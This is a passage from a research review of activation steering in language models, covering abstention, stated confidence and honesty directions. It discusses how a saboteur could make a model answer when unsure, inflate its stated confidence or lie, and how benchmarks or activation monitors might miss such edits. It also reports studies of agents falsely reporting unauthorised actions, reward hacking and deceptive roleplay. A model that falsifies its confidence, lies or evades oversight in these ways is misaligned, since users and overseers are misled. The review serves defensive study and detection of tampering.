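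In another test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model abstained on 41 more of the unknown-name questions, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. They then copied the feature's value from each unknown-name question into its known-name partner. If the feature alone signaled to the rest of the model that a name was unfamiliar, the model should then abstain on the known-name questions about as often as on the unknown-name ones.

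Copying the unknown-name feature's value moved abstention by 12 per cent of the natural difference (five of the 41 questions), and copying the known-name feature's value moved it by 5 per cent (two questions). Copying in the opposite direction, from known to unknown, removed 7 and 20 per cent of the difference respectively. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, although with only 148 pairs the test could have missed a modest effect.

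The known-name feature also failed a test based on nicknames. The model answers more accurately when a question uses a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it uses a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation at one token from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the known-name feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. This suggests that the information behind the gain was present at that token but not carried by this feature.

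These tests can detect an effect. When Che and Li set the refusal direction to a value typical of refused requests, refusals rose by 29 points.

Directions found by subtracting average activations, without an SAE, gave stronger results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the unknown-name value reproduced 89 per cent of the natural difference in abstention, but copying in the known-name value removed only 7 per cent. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name value reproduced 27 per cent and the known-name value removed 61 per cent.

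The 61 per cent figure matters because it is a reduction in abstention, equal to about 17 percentage points. The edit changed a value at one token to one copied from an ordinary question. Some effective edits therefore use values that occur naturally, and a check that looked only for extreme values could miss them.

### Why an edit can work without being the model's own mechanism

When someone adds a vector twice as long as the original activation, most of the result is the added vector, and the later layers receive a combination that ordinary prompts don't produce. Any later computation sensitive to that direction may react, including ones that the feature's small natural variations never set off. The added vector can therefore make a model say "I don't know" even if the model doesn't normally use that feature to do so.

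Che and Li therefore distinguish between features that can control a behaviour and features the model normally uses to produce it. Steering a feature shows only that it can control the behaviour. Showing that the model uses the feature requires changing it within its natural range and seeing the behaviour change too. By that standard, the published features are good indicators of whether a name is familiar, but they play little part in whether the model abstains.

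This is a problem for a researcher who wants to explain the model. It matters less to a saboteur, who needs only a change in the output. Still, an edit that works by overwhelming the later layers is unpredictable, so the person making it has to find a suitable strength for each model by trial and error. It also leaves the feature's values far outside their natural range, which anyone measuring the feature would see. But measuring it gives limited protection, because a model's abstention can change by routes that barely involve the feature.

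### Detecting ignorance is easier than controlling it

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) also found this gap between recognising a behaviour and changing it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, they tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the two groups using the model's activations at any layer from the fifth on, but the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

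They then tried to use what the classifier had found. Amplifying an SAE feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not change how often the model abstained. A direction obtained by subtraction also separated the groups perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers. Adding a direction built from words that typically open a cautious reply, such as "Unfortunately", reduced invented answers to about 40 per cent.

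Galeone and colleagues compared the direction that best detects invented names with the one that makes the model decline to answer. In four models from three families, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.12 to 0.20, so they were almost at right angles. The similarity did not predict which behaviours can be steered, although the researchers had hoped it might. Llama 3.2 1B had the same geometry as the others but abstained on every invented name.

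Galeone and colleagues could not control abstention with the direction they got by subtraction, which seems to conflict with Itai and colleagues' finding that such a direction does control it. The two teams used different models and paired their questions differently. Galeone and colleagues suspect that their direction captured differences in how the questions were structured. Itai and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only one part of each question.

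In a 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino used a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to repeat part of Ferrando and colleagues' work. The best single feature separated known from unknown names fairly well, scoring 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But steering with that feature alone did not improve the model's decisions about when to abstain.

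Ablating 200 features at once had a far larger effect than ablating 200 random ones. It made the model confabulate, although the result at first looked like better calibration. When Vicentino had Claude check the answers, the share of wrong answers about known names had risen from 62 to 77 per cent, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8 per cent to zero.

This is one of the few demonstrations of the harmful direction in a model of that size. It is an awkward example, though, because the model answered correctly only 8 per cent of the time before the edit, even though it was supposed to know the names. An edit that eliminates correct answers would also lower scores on any accuracy benchmark, unlike one that only stops the model from abstaining.

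### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied single neurons in the MLP layers instead of features or directions. They asked six models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, each trivia question several times and measured how much every neuron contributed to the right and wrong answers. They then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using as few neurons as possible.

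The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. In Llama 3.3 70B, it used about one in 100,000 and sorted 82.7 per cent of trivia answers correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for one that used randomly chosen neurons. The classifier also did well on answers about invented things in most of the models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than chance.

To find out what these "H-neurons" do, the researchers multiplied their activity by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3. They used four tests, which measured how often a model

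- accepted a false premise, such as a question about cats' feathers
- followed misleading information in the prompt
- gave up a correct answer when the user objected
- complied with harmful instructions.

All four generally became more frequent as the neurons became more active, though not smoothly in every model. The increase was about a quarter steeper in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with the user, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency. None of the four tests measured how often a model answers ordinary factual questions incorrectly.

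Two later studies did measure that, with different results.

| Study | Models altered | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six, 4 to 70 billion weights | Going along with false, misleading or harmful prompts | Rose as the neurons became more active |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three, 3 to 8 billion weights | Wrong answers in six subject areas | No detectable change |
| Cavus and colleagues | Two, 4 billion weights each | Correct answers to trivia or biomedical questions | Fell slightly when the neurons were silenced |

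Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, identified the neurons separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Silencing them changed the rate of wrong answers in the same subject by 0.0019, about a fifth of a percentage point. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activity had no detectable effect either. A classifier trained on one subject also worked poorly on the others, averaging 0.563 on the same scale from guessing to perfect, compared with 0.783 on its own subject.

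As they point out, their result doesn't contradict the original one, because they measured something else. In most of their tests, the model had to choose or classify, for instance to decide whether a piece of financial news was positive. These questions contain no false premise to accept and no user to please, so changing the model's tendency to please users might not affect its answers.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) partly confirmed the original claims in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The neurons again predicted wrong answers, and silencing them produced a statistically significant drop in correct answers, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent on trivia in Gemma and from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent on biomedical questions in the medical model.

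The fall in accuracy is surprising, because one might expect silencing neurons linked to hallucination to make a model more accurate. The scoring may explain some of it. The judge that Cavus and colleagues describe marks refusals as incorrect, so the score would drop if silencing the neurons made the model more cautious. The researchers also didn't test whether the edit damaged the model in general. On trivia, the comparison with random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2 per cent, so the hallucination-linked neurons may account for less than half of the fall.

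They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with others that the classifier had left out, and that repeating the selection on resampled data gave a partly different set. The classifier was apparently picking a few neurons from a larger group that carries the same information, which could explain why silencing only those few does so little.

H-neurons therefore look like a weak tool for making a model state more falsehoods. There is better evidence that amplifying them makes a model agree too readily with what the user believes. But amplifying them also increased compliance with harmful instructions, which developers test for.

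### Making a model answer when it should abstain

Most of the large effects in this research make a model say "I don't know" more often, which a product's users would soon notice. Making a model say it less often would be more harmful and harder to notice, but the evidence that researchers can do this is patchier.

Itai and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a model's tendency to say "I don't know" can be suppressed. When they subtracted a direction linked to abstention from the activations in Qwen3-4B's middle layers, the model abstained less on questions about invented things. Subtracting random vectors did not have this effect. The result was nearly the same when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

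Another result suggests answering may even be easier to produce than abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before each model wrote its first word, they took its score for the most likely word to begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention. The sign of the difference, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

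Averaged over the models, the difference was positive for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer and looked for the ones that mattered to the decision, which made up 5.2 per cent of the total in the median model. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, while those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Unlike these models, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to abstain by default, and the circuit may vary between models.

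Tenfold amplification of the components that favour answering almost eliminated abstention on questions the models could answer. Even thousandfold amplification of the components that favour abstention hardly reduced unsupported answers. Amplifying the components that favour answering should also make a model answer more of the questions it ought to decline. Its accuracy score might well rise anyway, because it would almost never abstain on questions it can answer.

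Galeone and colleagues report the result closest to what a saboteur would want. Llama 3.2 1B originally abstained on all 15 questions about invented things. When they applied a direction chosen to suppress abstention, at the best strength they tried, the model made up answers to 80 per cent of those questions, while its answers to 15 questions about real things did not get worse. A benchmark made up of questions about real things would not have revealed the change. But this was an exploratory test with 30 questions on a very small model. The corresponding intervention had little effect on Gemma 2 9B, where later computation damped it.

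Ferrando and colleagues saw weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B, and Gao and colleagues saw smaller shifts in larger models, which also suggests that larger models may be harder to manipulate. But size is not a dependable defence. Vicentino induced confabulation in a model with 27 billion weights, though its accuracy collapsed, and Lindsey and colleagues did so in a commercial model, though they worked prompt by prompt. No study covered here has made a large model abstain less across many subjects while leaving the rest of its behaviour intact.

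Standard safety tests might happen to catch such an alteration, because abstention and safety refusal overlap. A more direct test is to ask the model about people, books and places that don't exist. Someone who knows how often the original model abstained on a set of such questions could ask the copy in use the same questions and compare the rates, without access to its activations.

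## Directions that change how sure a model is

A model needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right in order to abstain when it should. Someone who wanted it to answer questions it should decline could alter that estimate instead of its recognition of names, and there is stronger evidence that altering the estimate works. Researchers have also changed the confidence a model expresses, in some cases after it had already answered.

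### Steering between answering and abstaining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied four models in four phases. They used 1,000 factual questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones.

1. The models had to pick an answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice, rescaled so that it matched how often the model was right. This rescaled probability is what they call confidence. They also asked each model to rate its own answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
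2. The same questions came with a fifth option, which was to abstain. Models abstained more on questions where their confidence had been low in the first phase. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 per cent, and Gemma 3 27B at about 38 per cent.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, the only one of the four whose activations they used for this, and counted how often it abstained.
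4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. Abstention rose as they raised the threshold.

To build the steering vector, they recorded Gemma's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it answered. They used only questions that it had answered correctly, so that the vector would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question they computed a margin:

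margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining

They chose 25 questions from those with the largest margins and 25 from those with the smallest, balanced so that Gemma had picked each option number about equally often. Average confidence was 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. The vector was the average activation of the first group minus that of the second.

They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. It abstained on 66.5 per cent of them at the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent at the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent between these extremes.

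This vector may not represent confidence in general. The margin includes the model's tendency to abstain, so the vector may partly be an abstention direction like the one Itai and colleagues found. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the answers. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so a large enough shift of this kind produces an answer by definition. Whatever the vector represents, a saboteur could use it to make the model answer more often.

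### How an accuracy score hides the extra errors

The table shows these percentages as numbers of answers per 1,000 questions. The middle row comes from the second phase, whose 1,000 questions included the 500 used for steering.

| Gemma 3 27B | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest steering towards low confidence | 198 | 137 | 665 | 59.2 |
| No steering | 416 | 312 | 272 | 57.1 |
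| Strongest steering towards high confidence | 499 | 431 | 70 | 53.7 |

Wrong answers more than triple between the two extremes, from 137 to 431. Right answers also rise, from 198 to 499, so a benchmark that counts only right answers would show a large improvement.

An attacker would start from the unsteered model, however, so the change would be smaller. Steering towards high confidence adds about 83 right answers and 119 wrong ones. The benchmark score rises from 41.6 to 49.9 per cent, while the number of false statements grows by 38 per cent. If the benchmark deducted one mark for each wrong answer, the score would fall from 104 marks to 68.

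These figures for the unsteered model are approximate. Kumaran and colleagues report 60.5 per cent accuracy on the questions it answered, which doesn't match their counts of right and wrong answers. If 60.5 per cent is correct, and the model abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions as it did in the steering test, steering adds about 65 right answers and 147 wrong ones. In both calculations, steering adds more wrong answers than right ones.

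The additional answers were right roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options. Some users might prefer a model that offers such guesses. The harm is to users who rely on the model to stay silent when unsure, such as those who act on every answer without checking it.

The attack also has less effect on a model that rarely abstains. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B as well but left it out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions.

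### Why the size of the edit matters

The steering vector was at most 6 per cent as long as the activation it was added to. The vectors that Ferrando and colleagues used for known and unknown names were about twice as long as the activations they were added to.

Adding a vector at right angles to an activation lengthens the activation and turns it. If the vector is 6 per cent as long as the activation, then by Pythagoras' theorem the activation becomes √(1 + 0.06²) ≈ 1.002 times as long. It turns by about 3 degrees, so it stays close to an ordinary activation. If the vector is 200 per cent as long, the activation becomes √(1 + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as long and turns by 63 degrees.

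A small edit should be less likely to garble the text, but this experiment could not test that because Gemma answered with only a single digit. The researchers also derived the vector from the same kind of prompt they applied it to, with the same numbered option for abstaining. The vector might need to be stronger in an ordinary conversation, or might not work there at all.

A monitor that checked only for activations of unusual length would probably miss an edit this small, but one that measured activations along the edited direction might catch it. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, like that of Qwen3-4B, a randomly oriented activation typically has a component of about 2 per cent of its length along any given direction (1/√2560). A shift of 6 per cent would be about three times that. Real activations are not randomly oriented, though, so the monitor's operator would first have to measure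 how much they normally vary along that direction.

### Changing the confidence a model states

A model's stated confidence is only loosely related to the probabilities behind its answers. In the four-phase study, the correlation was about 0.3 to 0.4. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that hedging words such as "probably" also often fail to reflect a model's internal confidence, and that readers may infer a different level of confidence from them than the model has.

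In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where a model's stated confidence comes from. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, then asked how confident it was. Steering at the line break immediately after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, but steering just before the answer did not. The model apparently evaluates its answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result and retrieves it if asked.

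In another test, they replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence answer, and an activation from a high-confidence question raised it in a low-confidence answer. The question and answer stayed the same, so an accuracy benchmark could not have detected any of these changes. The change in activations was also no larger than the usual difference between questions, which would make the edit hard to find by looking for abnormal values.

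Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured how stated confidence depends on steering strength in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could answer a question, without letting it answer. The next table shows the average rating on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. At a strength of 0.75, the steering vector is 75 per cent as long as the average activation.

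| Model | −0.75 | −0.25 | None | +0.25 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.8 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 28.3 | 48.5 | 65.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.2 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 71.3 | 77.0 |

In the base models, which had no chat training, stated confidence rose roughly in proportion to steering strength, although much less in Qwen than in the other two. A vector built only from mathematics problems also worked on general knowledge and trivia. When Miao and Ungar applied the same vectors to the chat versions, Llama's stated confidence ranged from 11.4 to 95.8. It was already 87.8 without steering, which left far more room to lower it than to raise it.

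Whether steering affects the model's answers depends on when it happens. If the model answers in one run and states its confidence in another, steering the second run doesn't change the answers. When Miao and Ungar had a model do both in the same response, stronger steering reduced its accuracy, so an ordinary benchmark might detect the change.

Steering can also change wording rather than numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that amplifying 20 features linked to uncertainty in Qwen3-4B made its replies about improbable events steadily less certain as the amplification increased. Replies about probable events changed little, and those that had been very certain stayed so. A single intervention may therefore affect some subjects much more than others.

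Someone without access to a model's internals can sometimes change its stated confidence with a prompt. Miao and Ungar got the low-confidence examples for their vector by prompting the model, for instance telling it to assume it was probably wrong. Steering gives finer control and leaves no instruction in the prompt for someone to find.

### What a false statement of confidence does to users

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its stated confidence is 95 per cent for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 50 per cent for the other 40, of which 20 are right. A careful user checks those 40, finds the 20 errors and misses only the three among the other 60. If someone alters the model so that its stated confidence is always 95 per cent, the user checks nothing and accepts all 23 errors. The model still gets 77 answers right, so its accuracy score does not change.

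Researchers measure such mismatches with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. In the example, the original model has an ECE of 0, because 57 out of 60 is 95 per cent and 20 out of 40 is 50 per cent. The altered model has an ECE of 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18, so a calibration test would reveal the change.

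Real models have some expected calibration error (ECE) before anyone alters them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, unaltered models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. These are extreme cases, since the models answered only 16 to 29 per cent of the questions correctly. But a tester who found a large ECE in a suspect model would still need to know the original model's ECE before concluding that someone had tampered with it.

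This overconfidence also limits how much harm an attacker can add. If a model already claims to be sure of nearly everything, its users learn little from its stated confidence and lose little if someone falsifies it. A well-calibrated model is a better target, because users have good reason to trust its warnings. Lowering its stated confidence could also lead users to disregard correct answers, although they would soon notice if the model were unsure of everything.

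Most of this research aims to make models better calibrated. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers of two models with 3 billion weights each. They steered ten of these components while each model was stating its confidence in an answer it had already given. On one set of factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama 3.2 3B.

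However, a low ECE can be misleading. In the example above, a model that stated 77 per cent confidence in every answer would also have an ECE of 0, but users could not tell from that figure which answers to check. A good test therefore also measures whether the model states lower confidence when it is wrong than when it is right.

Miao and Ungar chose the steering strength separately for each question. A classifier used the model's activations to estimate how likely the model's answer was to be right, and steering moved the stated confidence towards that estimate. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B. If developers adopt such corrections, steering will become a normal part of some products. Finding that a product steers its model wouldn't by itself show misuse, and a reviewer would have to check what the steering was set to do.

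### Longer answers and the "value axis"

Confidence also affects how carefully a model works on a long task. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model is on the right track. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. To find the direction, they took the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule, and subtracted the average activation before the words that satisfied the rule from the average after them.

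The resulting direction, the value axis, also reflected the model's confidence on unrelated tasks. The researchers gave the model 400 unfinished solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked whether each would reach the right answer. Steering towards high value produced more "yes" replies. The same steering produced fewer when they asked whether the answer would be wrong, so the steering was not simply making the model say "yes".

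Steering towards high value also made the model reconsider less often, as measured by phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". Its code became shorter and had fewer comments. The tests did not measure whether its solutions became less accurate. But a model that checks its work less may leave in errors it would otherwise have corrected, and a test of stated confidence would miss this harm.

Training can move a model along this axis unintentionally. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick one favourite word from a list. The favourite had the highest value on the list in 21 per cent of trials before training and 36 per cent afterwards. When they told 20 of these copies to use their favourite words as names in a program, the programs again became shorter and had fewer comments. A change in how confidently a model works is weak evidence of sabotage, because harmless training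 can cause it.

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affected accuracy in three models with 32 billion weights that write out long reasoning before answering. Weak steering towards high confidence from the first token shortened the responses by 8 to 20 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points on average.

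Olmo 3 had the largest loss on a hard test, falling from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. That is only six fewer correct solutions out of 120, so chance may account for some of the loss. Most of it disappeared when Cheng and colleagues began steering only after the model had written 5,000 tokens. They suggest that early overconfidence stops a model from reconsidering steps that the rest of its reasoning depends on. Much stronger steering produced degenerate text.

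This would be weak sabotage but easy to mistake for an improvement, because the altered model answers faster and almost as accurately. It might do more damage on problems where the model's first approach is usually wrong.

The largest models steered in these studies had 32 billion weights, and the leading commercial models may respond differently. The experiment that reduced abstention used multiple-choice questions, and in most of the experiments on stated confidence, the model gave a single rating. None of the studies steered a model in a deployed product, where it may also search the web or pass its answer to another program for checking. The studies also didn't test whether people who used a steered model made worse decisions, so the harm to users is still an inference from the models' outputs.

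## Features and directions linked to lying and honesty

A model steered to sound confident may still say what it internally represents as true. To make it say otherwise, an attacker would have to change its honesty. Several research groups have built tools that make models more honest, either by suppressing features linked to deception or by steering along an honesty direction. Both methods can be reversed, by amplifying those features or steering in the opposite direction, so a tool built to prevent lies might also produce them. Researchers have tested this in only a few experiments, and in most of them the prompt also told the model to lie or gave it a reason to.

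### Deception features and TruthfulQA

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered Llama 3.3 70B by adjusting SAE features through an online interface run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. They did not need to run the model themselves. They chose features whose labels mention deception or roleplay, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty", and set two to four at a time to negative values (suppression) or positive values (amplification).

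On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This gap of almost 200 questions is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 question categories that allowed a comparison.

However, Berg and colleagues do not report a score for the unsteered model, and the meaning of the result depends on it. If the unsteered model would score 0.44, suppression had no effect and amplification made the model much less truthful, which is what an attacker would want. If it would score 0.20, amplification had no effect, and the features are useful only for making the model more truthful. If it would score 0.60, steering in either direction lowered the score, most likely because it disrupted the model in general. They also report no comparison with random features, which would have helped to identify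 such a disruption.

The scoring makes the result even harder to interpret. A language model labelled each answer either truthful or deceptive, without a reference answer. Evasive or garbled answers had to get one of these two labels, and an honest mistake counted the same as a lie. The amplified model's published replies to other questions are fluent, so severe damage to the model is unlikely. But some of the features concern roleplay, and a model playing a character might repeat a popular myth because the character would believe it.

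*The Secret Agenda* (2025), another study of Llama 3.3 70B, suggests that the labels on such features are unreliable. In a game where players hide their roles, the model was the Slugmaster but told the other players that it was a Snail. It kept lying when the researchers turned deception-related features down as far as they could, and also when they turned them up. One of these features had the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as a feature that Berg and colleagues used. The experiment showed that suppressing features with such labels does not always make a lying model honest. It could not show whether amplifying them makes an honest model lie, because the model was already lying.

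### Keeping and revealing a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, steered features in both directions and counted the results separately. They used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks similar to sparse autoencoders. Instead of rebuilding an activation, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder:

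MLP(x) ≈ D(E(x))

This lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence those in later layers, as Lindsey and colleagues did with a similar network in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The study used Qwen3-4B and 100 prompts. In each prompt, the system message contained a random word, such as "xhf2l1jk", and an instruction to keep it hidden. The user then asked for the word. The researchers called a reply deceptive if it withheld the word and non-deceptive if it revealed it. Withholding the word is not the same as lying, since a model that says it can't share the word is being honest about keeping a secret.

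By tracing the influence of words such as "hidden" and "confidential", they found 112 features that could change the outcome, and then steered the ten that appeared most often. They changed each feature in proportion to its existing value x:

x' = x + 5x for amplification, and x' = x − 5x for suppression

Amplification therefore multiplies a feature by six, while suppression takes it well past zero, to −4x.

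| Steering | Replies that had withheld the word | Replies that had revealed the word |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 100% now revealed it | None changed |
| Amplification | 50% now revealed it | 21% now withheld it |

Amplifying the "deception" features often had the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose the model originally withheld the word in a share p of the prompts. After amplification, it would withhold it in half of those prompts and 21 per cent of the others, or 0.5p + 0.21(1 − p) overall. This is higher than p only if p was below about 30 per cent, so a model that usually withheld the word would do so less often after amplification.

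The formula may explain part of the asymmetry, because multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero. This kind of amplification therefore cannot introduce secrecy where the model shows none.

Some of the 21 per cent might also be damaged output, because a garbled reply would not contain the secret word and so would count as deceptive. Groups of ten other features from the same list changed significantly fewer replies, so damage is a less likely explanation, though still possible. Damage can't explain the suppression result, because a garbled reply would be very unlikely to reproduce a random eight-character word.

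Suppressing two of the ten features together, those labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", changed every deceptive reply, compared with an average of 45.8 per cent for other pairs from the ten. Amplifying the same pair changed 17.3 per cent of the non-deceptive replies, compared with 3.7 per cent for other pairs.

These features would be more useful to an attacker who wanted a model to disclose confidential instructions than to one who wanted it to mislead its users. However, Lim, Leow and Chia tried only one steering strength on one small model, so amplification might work better under other conditions.

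### Honesty steering as a repair

The best results come from steering towards honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake at work, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected person asks about it. Each scenario had two system prompts, identical except that one ended by telling the model to report truthfully and the other by telling it to deflect. They trained a classifier to distinguish Llama 3.3 70B's activations during the two kinds of reply. From the classifier, they obtained an honesty direction d and a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations.

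In their most effective method, steering leaves a token alone if its projection on d is above the boundary. Otherwise it moves the projection to a fixed target s on the honest side:

x' = x + (s − x·d)d, if x·d < m

On new scenarios, the model's honesty averaged 93 out of 100 with the truthful system prompt and 24 with the malicious one. Steering raised the average with the malicious prompt to 77. Steering with the same direction raised the model's score on the MASK honesty test from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. In a game where some players must lie to win, steering the liars raised their opponents' win rate from 49 to 95 per cent.

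The researchers extracted the direction from the original Llama model, but it also worked on a version that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. That version's MASK score had fallen to 46.2 per cent, and steering raised it to 79.4 per cent. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore still work in later ones, which would help both attackers and defenders.

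This method made Llama worse at ordinary tasks because many of its activations on harmless prompts fell below the boundary, so steering moved them too. A gentler method, which moves each token's activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, preserved the model's abilities better and still reached 75.5 per cent on MASK.

Most of the improvement under malicious prompts depended on steering the model while it processed the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply tokens, honesty reached 42 instead of 77. The direction may therefore partly represent the model's tendency to follow instructions to deceive. If so, reversing it would make the model more likely to follow such an instruction, but someone would still have to give one. The researchers tested only steering towards honesty.

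Steering towards honesty can also lower a model's honesty score. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) raised the MASK score of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0 per cent by spreading the steering over many layers. But when they steered a single layer towards honesty, the score fell from 27.0 to 24.4 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 23.4 to 20.9 in Qwen2.5 14B. The drops are small, but they mean the sign of a vector does not reliably predict its effect.

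A direction that detects lies may not control them. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examines AI agents that take unauthorised actions and then report on what they did. Steering one agent along an honesty direction reduced false reports from 71 to 44 per cent. Thirty reports changed from false to true and nine from true to false. The direction that best predicted a lie was at right angles to the honesty direction, and steering along it either failed to reduce lying or ruined the reports. Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting invented names and making a model decline to answer. An attacker with a published lie detector could therefore not necessarily use it to make the model lie.

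### Reversing the sign

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, tested steering both toward and away from honesty. They built an honesty vector for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 pairs of prompts asking for truthful or untruthful statements. They then told the model to lie and measured how often it was honest anyway.

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, studied QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one experiment, they gave it a fact, told it that it could lie or be honest, and asked a yes-or-no question about the fact. They steered it with a deception vector built by comparing neutral prompts with prompts that threatened to delete the model if it told the truth. In another experiment, the model played a role with something to hide, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and another language model scored how deceptive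 its replies were.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports lie rates for a related direction. The researchers derived it from reward hacking, in which a model exploits how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. They steered toward and away from this direction in six scenarios, with 20 stories in each. The table gives the average lie rate across the scenarios, with equal steering strength each way.

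| Study | Model or setting | Measure | Towards honesty | Unsteered | Towards lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, told to lie | Honest answers (%) | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B, told it may lie | False answers (%) | Not tested | 0 | 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B, playing a role | Deception score (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking* | Six scenarios | Lies (%) | 27 | 33 | 41 |

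Every result in the table is in the expected direction, so reversing an honesty vector seems to make models less honest. It is less clear how much this would help an attacker.

Llama was already following an instruction to lie, and reversed steering only eliminated the 20 per cent of answers in which it had failed to lie. To see what else the vector changed, Huan and colleagues ran MMLU. Reversed steering at half strength lowered the score from 61.3 to 57.1 per cent, while the same amount of steering towards honesty lowered it to 59.4 per cent. The larger drop might mean that the model had begun to lie on a few ordinary questions, or only that the vector disrupted it. It is much larger than the half a point that models lose on average when someone removes their refusals, so a developer who compared the scores before and after would have a good chance of noticing.

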